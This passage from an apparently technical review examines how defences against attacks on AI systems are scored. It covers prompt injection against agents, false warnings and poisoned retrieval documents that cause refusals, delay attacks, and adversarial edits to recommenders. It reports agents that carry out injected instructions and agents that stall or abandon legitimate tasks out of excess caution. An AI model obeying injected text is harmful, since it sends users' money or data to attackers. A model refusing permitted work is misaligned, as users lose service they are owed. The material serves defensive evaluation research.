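Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's invoice, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice to send money to another account. Three hypothetical agents each pay the plumber in 80 of 100 runs without the attack. With the attack, they do this:

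| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only the plumber | 76 | 30 | 50 |
| Pays both | 2 | 0 | 28 |
| Pays only the attacker | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pays nobody | 20 | 68 | 20 |
| **Attacker paid** | **4** | **2** | **30** |
| **Plumber paid** | **78** | **30** | **78** |

Agent B has the best integrity score, but it leaves the plumber unpaid in 70 runs, up from 20. It may be stopping work whenever it notices a suspicious instruction. Agent C pays the plumber as often as agent A does, but also pays the attacker in 30 runs.

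Agent C's utility under attack is 50% by AgentDojo's definition, not 78%, because paying the attacker is a harmful side effect. That definition is useful for measuring how often the agent completes the task without harm, but it counts the same harm in two scores. An evaluator who wants to measure availability separately should count every run in which the agent pays the plumber, even if it also pays the attacker. Publishing all four outcomes would let readers calculate either version.

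Among the models tested in 2024, GPT-4o completed 69% of user tasks without an attack and 50% with one, and the attacker succeeded in 48% of cases. Command R+ had an attack success rate of 1%, but it completed a quarter of user tasks even without an attack. It may have been too weak to do what the attacker asked. Debenedetti and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a detector that aborts the run when it suspects an injection. Attack success fell to about 8%, but utility under attack fell from 50% to 21%, much like agent B's.

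Some lost utility results from the benchmark's design. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives an example in which the injection replaces the contents of a bill that the user wants to pay, so no agent could complete the task. An evaluator could detect this problem by rerunning the task with harmless text in place of the injection. Any utility lost in that run comes from the missing information, not from the attacker's instructions.

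### Scores for models from 2025 and 2026

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested 19 models on 40 tasks that an agent carries out by typing computer commands, such as fixing bugs and deploying software. A language model judged whether each run completed the user's task and whether the attack compromised it. The judge counts a run as compromised if the injected text influenced the agent's actions, which is a looser test than AgentDojo's. These are the results for five of the newer models:

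| Model | User tasks done, no attack | User tasks done, under attack | Runs compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 94.3% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 87.8% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 92.5% | 69.3% | 41.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 8.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 42.5% | 3.2% |

GPT-5 behaves like agent C. Its last two percentages add up to 120.6%, so in at least 20.6% of runs it completed the user's task and also acted on the injection. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it often treats injected instructions as a legitimate part of the task. A user who checked only whether the task was done would usually miss the attack.

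Claude Haiku 4.5 looks more like agent B. It lost 22.4 points of utility, and the compromised runs can explain at most 8.4 of them, so at least 14 points would come from runs that were not compromised. But the benchmark also scores runs with automatic tests, which show a loss of 9.2 points and 8.6% of runs compromised. By that measure, the compromised runs could explain nearly all of the loss.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate of compromised runs, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. A spending limit cut many of its runs short, and an agent that stops early has less opportunity to follow a hidden instruction.

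Small differences in utility mean little here. The researchers ran each task once per model without an attack, so a single task changes the no-attack score by 2.5 points, more than GPT-5's apparent gain of 1.8. They also ran each attack only on tasks with a suitable place to hide it, so some tasks count more in the score under attack than in the no-attack score. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses AgentDojo, avoids this mismatch by removing the injections but keeping the same schedule of tasks.

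That paper also includes a clear example of a good integrity score that partly reflects inaction. With its default prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out the attacker's goal, but it often put off payments when the request lacked details. The researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports much lower attack success rates from a public competition, ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the rate per attempt understates what persistent attackers can do, since contestants achieved 13 of the 37 harmful goals at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 and all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are integrity scores, and they don't show how often the agent still completed the user's task.

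### Refusals and false warnings

Counting refusals is a poor way to measure lost availability. In INFUSE, no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs, although several lost more than ten points of utility. A refusal can also be harmless if the agent rejects only the injected instruction and then finishes the user's task.

*NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, reports separate rates for unsafe, useful and blocked actions. With a second language-model check, the unsafe rate was 10.0%, the useful rate 84.6% and the blocked rate 15.0%. These add up to more than 100%, so some runs count in two categories, and a blocked action does not always mean a failed task.

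Sometimes an attacker only wants the system to refuse. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, studied false warnings, such as an invented compliance notice, that make an agent abandon legitimate work. Each of 51 tasks had a clean version and one with a warning added to the original content, so the information needed for the task was still there. Xiao counted the pairs in which the agent completed the clean version but not the one with the warning, first with a normal prompt and then with one that told the agent to prioritize caution.

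Xiao's percentages are shares of all 51 pairs. The table converts them to counts and divides by the number of clean tasks each model completed:

| Model | Normal prompt: clean tasks done | Lost to the warning | Cautious prompt: clean tasks done | Lost to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 11 (22%) | 46 | 33 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 14 (31%) | 36 | 21 (58%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49 | 5 (10%) | 49 | 44 (90%) |

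The cautious prompt did not change how many clean tasks Gemini 3 Flash completed, so a test without an attack would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5.4 completed nine fewer clean tasks with the cautious prompt. The published rates for that model, 27.5% and 41.2%, understate the change because tasks it fails even without an attack can't count as lost.

Some pairs will count as lost by chance, since Xiao ran each version only once. If GPT-5.4 failed any task 12% of the time at random, about 0.88 × 0.12 = 11% of pairs would count as lost even if the warning had no effect. That would account for five or six of the 14 losses. The true number is probably lower, because hard tasks tend to fail both times. Running the clean version twice would show how many pairs are lost by chance.

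Xiao also tested attacks in which the attacker can change the official approval record. The agents then stopped in 93% to 100% of cases, which Xiao counts as correct behaviour because the record did withhold approval. The user still loses the service, but because of a failure in the record-keeping rather than in the agent's judgment.

### Planted answers and withheld answers

A retrieval system searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker who can add a document might want the system to give a particular false answer or no answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) assigns documents that induce refusals to a separate denial-of-service class.

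Suppose an evaluator tests each kind of attack on the same 100 questions:

| | No attack | Attack to plant an answer | Attack to cause a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Attacker's answer | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| No answer | 10 | 35 | 85 |

The attack that tries to plant an answer succeeds on 50 questions. It also makes the system stop answering 25 others, and these count as failures in the attacker's success rate. The attack that tries to cause refusals succeeds on 75 of the 90 questions that the system used to answer, or 83%. Users lose 75 correct answers in both cases, so an evaluator should record refusals even when the attacker wasn't trying to cause them.

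Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, used this kind of score for refusals. Of the questions the system answered before the attacker added a document, they counted those it no longer answered afterwards as "jammed". With documents optimized for each question, the share jammed ranged from 28% to 73% across six open models. The score doesn't depend on whether the original answer was correct, so replacing a false answer with a refusal also counts as a loss.

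Here one number measures both the attacker's success and the harm to people who ask the targeted question. Collateral damage needs a separate test on other questions. Shafran and colleagues found that the system never retrieved the added documents for any other question in their sample, so the documents couldn't have changed those answers. But they drew only 100 questions at random from each of two large data sets, so few were likely to be close to a targeted one. Related questions would be a harder test, just as close competitors are a harder test in a ranking.

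During retrieval, an added document could push out one that contained the answer, because the system passed on only five documents per question. Shafran and colleagues checked for this and found that the refusals came from the added document's content, not just from the loss of another document.

Refusals are hard to recognize because models phrase them in many ways. In one case, the model repeated details from the question before declining to answer. On an automatic similarity measure, where higher means closer, this response scored 0.78 against the original answer and only 0.34 against the refusal the attacker was aiming for. The researchers therefore asked another language model whether each response answered the question, and searched the responses for the words "I don't know".

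Ordinary safety scores don't measure this weakness. Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher safety scores tended to be easier to jam, perhaps because the scores partly reward reluctance to answer.

### Delay and computing cost

A hidden instruction to do a long task first can reduce availability without changing any answer, like the energy-latency attacks on predictive systems. Vassilev and colleagues describe this harm but do not measure it. AgentDojo's scores do not include time, so they would not reflect the harm if the agent eventually finished the user's task.

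Suppose a service can handle ten requests at once and each takes four seconds, so it can complete 150 a minute. Hidden instructions then make one request in ten take 60 seconds. The average time rises to

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6 seconds

and capacity falls to 62.5 requests a minute. If users send 100 a minute, the queue grows by about 37 every minute, and people whose requests involve no malicious text have to wait too.

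The median processing time is still four seconds, because nine requests in ten are unaffected. An evaluator should therefore also report the mean and the slowest few percent, and include queueing time. The total energy or computation used, divided by the number of completed tasks, measures the burden on the operator, while the share of tasks completed before a deadline measures the effect on users.

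When an agent has a spending limit, extra costs leave tasks unfinished, which can show up as lower utility under attack. But the limit can also make the agent look harder to attack than it is, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in INFUSE show.

### Several sellers in one AI answer

Products also compete for places when a language model recommends them. Puerto and colleagues gave a model ten product descriptions and asked it to recommend the best five in order. They then rewrote one description and measured how many places the product rose. These edits were honest, but the same measure works for attacks.

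The most effective edit added a summary at the start of the description. With GPT-4o mini and retail products, it raised a product by 0.36 places on average. It improved the rank in 26.2% of cases, worsened it in 12.8% and left it unchanged in the rest. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same edit lowered products by 0.32 places on average. Putting a product first in GPT-4o mini's input raised it by 2.77 places, so an attacker may gain far more by manipulating the search stage than by rewriting a description.

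As noted earlier, the gains shrink as more sellers adopt an edit, and a simple calculation shows what this could mean for the others. It assumes that all ten products have a rank and that the gain falls in a straight line from 0.36 with one adopter to zero with ten:

| Sellers who adopt the edit | Places each of them gains | Places each other seller loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
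| 9 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | |

An evaluator who tracked only the adopters would see the edit become less effective but miss that the loss to each remaining seller grows ninefold. Under these assumptions, a seller ranks 0.36 places higher by adopting the edit than by holding out, whatever the others do, but nobody gains once everyone has adopted it. Puerto and colleagues cite earlier research that found a prisoner's dilemma among sellers using real attacks, where each has a reason to attack although all would be better off if none did.

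To find out whether shoppers also get worse recommendations, an evaluator would need to know which of the ten products suited each shopper and check whether the model's five recommendations still included those products.

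## Judging a defence on both measures

A defence can stop an attack and still leave a platform worse off than the attack would have. An evaluator therefore needs to measure how much the attacker still gains, how well the system serves everyone else during an attack, and how well it serves them when nobody is attacking.

### Why two readings are not enough

In the shop with 1,000 users, suppose an altered photo puts the promoted item in 300 more lists. The table compares three hypothetical defences.

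| | No defence | Ignore all photos | Ignore photos after an alarm | Filter every photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the promoted item gains | 300 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Users who find the item they want, under attack | 94 | 40 | 40 | 96 |
| Users who find the item they want, no attack | 100 | 40 | 99 | 97 |

A ranker that ignores photos stops every photo attack, but it has almost no other information for ranking new items. The alarm looks nearly perfect to an evaluator who leaves out the middle row. A rival shop can also easily use the alarm to do damage, because one doctored photo sets it off. The filter lets the attacker keep a tenth of the gain, but it serves users best during the attack.

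A defence can also leave normal performance almost unchanged because it has little effect of any kind. Guan and colleagues tried three defences against VENOMREC, their attack with planted reviews and pictures, on Amazon clothing data. The hit rate for items users wanted hardly changed, but the promoted item still appeared in 68% to 72% of top-20 lists, compared with 72% without a defence. The least effective of the three looks for suspicious user histories and does not clean the altered reviews or pictures.

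### Adversarial training that helped the insider

AMR uses the same scoring formula as VBPR but trains differently. At each step, the training program finds a small disturbance that does the most harm to the ranking, then adjusts the model to rank well both with and without it. For an item the user has interacted with and one the user has not, it minimizes

−ln σ(d) − λ ln σ(d′)

Here d is the first item's score minus the second's, d′ is the same difference under the disturbance, and σ converts a difference to a number between 0 and 1. The weight λ, which Liu and Larson set to 1, controls how much the disturbed case counts. These are their HR@5 results on Amazon men's clothing:

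| | VBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items, no attack | 0.0191 | 0.0289 |
| Ordinary items, insider attack | 0.0190 | 0.0238 |
| Cold item, no attack | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |
| Cold item, insider attack | 0.2678 | 0.7476 |
| Cold item, expert attack | 0.0150 | 0.0185 |
| Cold item, pasting attack | 0.0027 | 0.0007 |

AMR raised the ordinary items' hit rate by about half. Even under the insider's attack, its hit rate for ordinary items was higher than VBPR's with no attack. But the insider's item reached about 25,600 users' lists with AMR, almost three times the 9,200 it reached with VBPR. An evaluator who measured only availability would still have chosen AMR. On Tradesy, the insider's hit rate also rose, from 0.0783 to 0.2858. Liu and Larson conclude that AMR is vulnerable but do not discuss why it did worse than VBPR.

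The gain in accuracy may not benefit all ordinary items either. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) examines APR, a related method that disturbs the embeddings of users and items. APR had improved accuracy by about 11% in earlier research, but Anelli and colleagues found that it also favoured popular items more strongly and reduced both novelty and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone.

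The cause is how the training pairs are chosen, since the items to raise come from users' histories and the items to lower are picked at random. In one of the two data sets, the most popular fifth of the films had 65% of the interactions, so they received 65% of the upward pushes but only about a fifth of the downward ones. In ordinary training, the pushes fade once the model puts most pairs in the right order. APR adds a second push from the disturbed case, and this push stays large, so the imbalance keeps growing. A seller of little-known items could lose exposure even as average accuracy improves.

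### What a filter does to honest photos

A platform can try to clean the photos instead of retraining the ranker. Liu and Larson compressed 100 attacked photos as JPEGs, or reduced the number of bits per pixel value, until the promoted item's hit rate fell to that of an unaltered cold item. This worked against the insider only for DVBPR on the Tradesy data. The expert's photos were easier to neutralize but often needed strong compression or bit reduction.

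Liu and Larson applied the treatment only to attacked photos, so their test gives only the first of the three readings. A platform can't tell which photos to treat and would have to compress them all. Liu and Larson point out that a photo at a tenth of its original size, or with two or three bits per value, retains little information about the product. The loss for honest sellers could be large, but the test didn't measure it.

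Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) did measure it in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, for a different filter, a neural network trained to remove disturbances from photos. With no attack, the filter lowered VBPR's HR@5 on Amazon men's clothing from 0.3122 to 0.3118, a difference of about 14 of the 34,244 users. These rates are much higher than Liu and Larson's because each wanted item competed with only 100 random ones.

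Yin and colleagues then altered photos to make the recommendations worse in general, which is an attack on availability:

| HR@5 of wanted items | No attack | One-step attack (FGSM) | Repeated attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBPR | 0.3122 | 0.0098 | 0.0000 |
| AMR | 0.3145 | 0.0092 | 0.0000 |
| Filter | 0.3118 | 0.2819 | 0.0315 |
| Filter with random resizing | 0.3112 | 0.2799 | 0.1480 |

AMR was the best of the four with no attack, but it was no better than plain VBPR under either attack. The filter kept most of the quality under the one-step attack, but even the better version lost more than half of it under the repeated attack.

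For promotion attacks, the paper reports the prediction shift but no hit rate. The filter reduced the insider's shift from 7.13 to 0.32 at the largest disturbance.

### Training against edits that creators really make

In *Band Together*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) designed a form of adversarial training for recommenders that use both images and text. Their method, UAT-MC, treats every item as a possible target. It disturbs the image and text embeddings together and pushes the two disturbances in the same direction, which makes the simulated attack stronger. In tests with VBPR on Amazon sports goods, the strongest attack raised the share of top-50 lists containing the average promoted item from 0.025% to 7.28% without the defence, and from 0.024% to 0.026% with it. The defence lowered NDCG@10 by 12% in the absence of an attack. Xian and colleagues do not report recommendation quality for ordinary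 items during an attack.

The near-total protection depends on the attack being no larger than the size used in training, which was 10% of an embedding's length. When the researchers trained with 2.5% and attacked with 10%, the promoted items' hit rate still rose about 140-fold.

Real edits can be larger than that. In a 2026 study of short videos, Wang and colleagues tested UAT-MC and other defences against captions, stickers and hashtags. The attack raised new videos by an average of 29.2 percentile points in their undefended ranker, which reads a video's cover, title and frames. With UAT-MC, the attack still raised them by 16.5 points, and NDCG@10 fell by 13.1%. Training with larger disturbances made the recommendations collapse.

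AMR cut the attack's gain to 2.4 points but lowered NDCG@10 by 36%. Both effects seem to depend heavily on the strength of the disturbance used in training. On a simpler ranker that reads only covers and titles, AMR with a disturbance a fifth as large lowered NDCG@10 by less than 3% but left 30.4 points of the attack's 32.0-point gain.

Wang and colleagues also built a defence called strategic training, which trains on real edits. They prepared 12 edits for each of 8,000 pairs of a video and an unrelated audience. Every three passes through the data, they use the current model to find the edit that would help each video most, and training then penalizes any change this edit causes in the audience's average score. Another term ensures that new footage in the video itself can still raise its rank. This defence left 16.4 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 13.8%, almost the same result as UAT-MC.

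Hiding the text on covers did not help, because titles and hashtags could do the same work.

### Evidence-First Ranking

All these defences keep the cover and title but try to make the model less sensitive to them. Wang and colleagues found that new videos could be ranked without either. A ranker that used only the body of the video put the right new video in a user's top 100 in 17.0% of cases, compared with 11.3% for the ranker that also used covers and titles. The body-only ranker did much worse on older videos, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0210 compared with 0.0475.

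Their defence, Evidence-First Ranking (EFR), therefore leaves the ranking of older videos alone and scores new ones mainly from the body. It works in four steps:

1. It takes 16 frames from across the video, blurs out any text in them and averages their embeddings, weighting each frame by its share of the running time. A small network converts the average to an embedding ẑ of length 1.
2. It computes a second embedding r from the cover and title, with a length of at most 1. A gate σ between 0 and 1 reduces its influence when the cover and title don't match the frames.
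3. It adds the two to get the video's final embedding, z = ẑ + γσr. The platform chooses γ, which caps the influence of the cover and title.
4. It merges new and older videos by rank percentile. Each model ranks the whole catalogue for the user, and a video's percentile in its own model's ranking decides its place in the final list.

The cap leads to a short proof. The user's embedding h also has length 1, and the score is the dot product

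h·z = h·ẑ + γσ(h·r)

The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so h·r lies between −1 and 1. Since σ is at most 1, the last term lies between −γ and γ. The score therefore cannot exceed h·ẑ + γ, whatever a creator writes or pastes on the cover. A single edit can raise the score by up to 2γ if the original cover and title were lowering it by γ.

The limit on the score also limits the rank. Suppose a new video has a body score of 0.30, its original cover and title add nothing, and γ is 0.02. No edit can then raise its score above 0.32. If 6,000 of 20,000 videos score above 0.30 and 4,500 score above 0.32, the video can rise from the 30th percentile to the 22.5th at best, a gain of 7.5 points. A higher score never worsens a video's place in the merged list, so the same reasoning applies there. The certified limit is the largest possible gain averaged over an audience.

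Merging by percentile matters because the two models' scores are on different scales. When Wang and colleagues merged standardized scores instead, new videos filled 46% of the top ten and NDCG@10 fell by 34%.

With γ at 0.02, the tightest nonzero setting, the strongest attack Wang and colleagues found gained 5.4 points, and the certified limit was 7.5. The limit is higher partly because it assumes the worst possible cover for each user separately, whereas a real video shows everyone the same cover. NDCG@10 fell by just under 4%, from 0.0469 to 0.0451. But they had fixed γ at 0.1 before they saw any results. At that setting the attack gained 17.4 points, more than it did against UAT-MC, and the certified limit was 27.7.

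### A guarantee for one measure only

EFR's certificate concerns integrity, because it limits how far one video can rise. It doesn't limit how many creators edit their covers, so many edited videos could together crowd out others. Wang and colleagues don't report quality for ordinary videos during an attack. If only one video is edited, the one-place limit should keep the loss small.

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a guarantee about availability instead. The method trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and recommends the items that most of them choose. If 10 of 1,000 accounts are fake, a random group of 50 contains no fakes about 60% of the time, so the fakes can change only some of the votes. From the votes, the method calculates a number r for each user. At least r of the N items the user would have seen without the fake accounts stay on the list,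 whatever ratings those accounts give.

A promoted item has to appear only once in a user's list. Even if PORE guaranteed nine of every user's ten items, an attacker could in principle put the promoted item in the tenth place in every list and reach a hit rate of 100%. Jia and colleagues designed the guarantee for attacks that degrade the whole system, so a platform worried about promotion would need a separate limit on the promoted item.

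### The creator who repeats a title

A defence can also harm creators who edit their covers honestly. Wang and colleagues tested this by printing a video's own title on its cover and measuring how its rank changed for people who had really commented on it. They also attacked the same rankers with keywords and fonts that strategic training had not seen. The table gives both results in percentile points:

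| | Honest creator | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | −10.3 | +17.9 |
| UAT-MC | −0.6 | +19.5 |
| AMR | −0.9 | +18.9 |
| Strategic training | −6.7 | +10.0 |
| Strategic training that penalizes only rises | −39.6 | −22.7 |

This tests availability because the creator isn't attacking anyone and the video is an ordinary item. The last row is the model mentioned earlier that ranks any edited video lower. Training penalized the model when an edit raised a score but not when an edit lowered it, so the model could easily avoid the penalty by ranking edited videos lower. The usual version of this training penalizes changes in both directions.

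A defence's effect on honest creators is the difference between their loss with the defence and their loss with the undefended ranker. The honest creator lost 10.3 points with the undefended ranker and 6.7 with strategic training, so strategic training didn't cause the loss and may have reduced it. Only the version in the last row clearly increased the loss.

AMR stopped nothing here, so this row probably describes a weaker version than the one that cut the gain to 2.4 points. Together, the two results don't show that AMR both defeats the attack and spares honest creators.

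This test does not include EFR. The proof limits how far an honest edit can lower an item's score, but not how many places the item could fall in the ranking. A ranker that uses only the body would score exactly zero in both columns. The test also covers only one kind of honest edit, so the results for others, such as subtitles or colour correction, are unknown.

### Plotting defences on two axes

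An evaluator can compare defences by plotting the share of quality the system loses under each one on the horizontal axis and the attacker's remaining gain on the vertical axis. The best position is the bottom left corner. The evaluator can discard any defence that another one beats on both axes.

The table does this for the tests by Wang and colleagues. "Body only" means EFR with γ set to zero, and "random edits" means training to ignore randomly chosen edits. Each loss is relative to the undefended ranker in the same set of tests. That ranker scored 0.0475 in the tests of trained defences and 0.0469 in the tests of merged lists.

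| Defence | NDCG@10 lost | Gain left, in points | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 29.2 | |
| EFR, γ = 0.2 | 0.9% | 23.4 | |
| EFR, γ = 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.4 | |
| Random edits | 2.5% | 23.3 | EFR, γ = 0.1 |
| Body only | 3.2% | 0 | |
| EFR, γ = 0.05 | 3.6% | 10.9 | Body only |
| EFR, γ = 0.02 | 3.8% | 5.4 | Body only |
| UAT-MC | 13.1% | 16.5 | Body only |
| Strategic training | 13.8% | 16.4 | Body only |
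| AMR | 36.0% | 2.4 | Body only |

Ignoring covers and titles altogether is better on both of the plot's axes than the setting that gives EFR its best-known result. The case for γ = 0.02 rests on a measure that the plot leaves out, which is how often the right new video appears in the top 100. This happened in 17.0% of cases with γ = 0.02 and 16.4% with the body-only version, a difference of about 240 of 38,776 cases. A platform would have to decide whether that gain is worth giving attackers 5.4 points.

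Small gaps on the plot may also be noise. The gain remaining after strategic training ranged from 13.3 to 19.6 points across training runs, so its position relative to UAT-MC is not meaningful.

A more serious problem is that the plot does not show harm to honest creators. In a single training run, the version of strategic training that penalizes only rises had an NDCG@10 of 0.0478 and a gain of −15.4 points. It would beat every defence in the table, although it is the one that pushes honest creators down by almost 40 points. Integrity also suffers when an item ranks too low, so the vertical axis should show the distance from zero. Even then, this version would stay on the plot, with no loss of quality and a distance of 15.4 points. The evaluator therefore needs to run the honest-creator test first and plot only the defences that pass.

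Most defences also have a setting that trades one measure against the other, so the results for each form a curve. Xian and colleagues plot such curves for UAT-MC by varying the weights in its training, and find that settings with better recommendations usually leave the attacker a larger gain. Comparing defences at only one setting each can make a good method look bad because it was poorly tuned.

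### Where the order changes

The order in the table comes from one data set and one kind of ranker. When Wang and colleagues switched to a ranker that also learns from interactions with older videos, strategic training left 4.8 points and lost 1.1% of NDCG@10. EFR with γ at 0.02 did worse on both measures, leaving 5.4 points and losing 4.5%. With CLIP as the image network instead, EFR lost 6.1%. The loss of less than 4% applies only to the main setup.

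On a second, smaller data set with 3,687 users, EFR still limited the attack to between 5.0 and 5.6 points and did not lower NDCG@10. But using only the body no longer gave an advantage. With CLIP, the body-only version found the right new video in 2.5% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the undefended ranker. Wang and colleagues expect the body to be less useful for videos such as static slideshows, where a platform might choose a larger γ and accept a weaker guarantee.

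The certificate also assumes that the video itself stays the same. A creator who replaced 5% of the running time with footage from a video popular with the target audience gained about 3.4 points, and one who replaced half of it gained 23.9. Wang and colleagues argue that a ranker should respond to such a change, since the video's content is different. The ranking score doesn't show whether the creator had any right to the footage.
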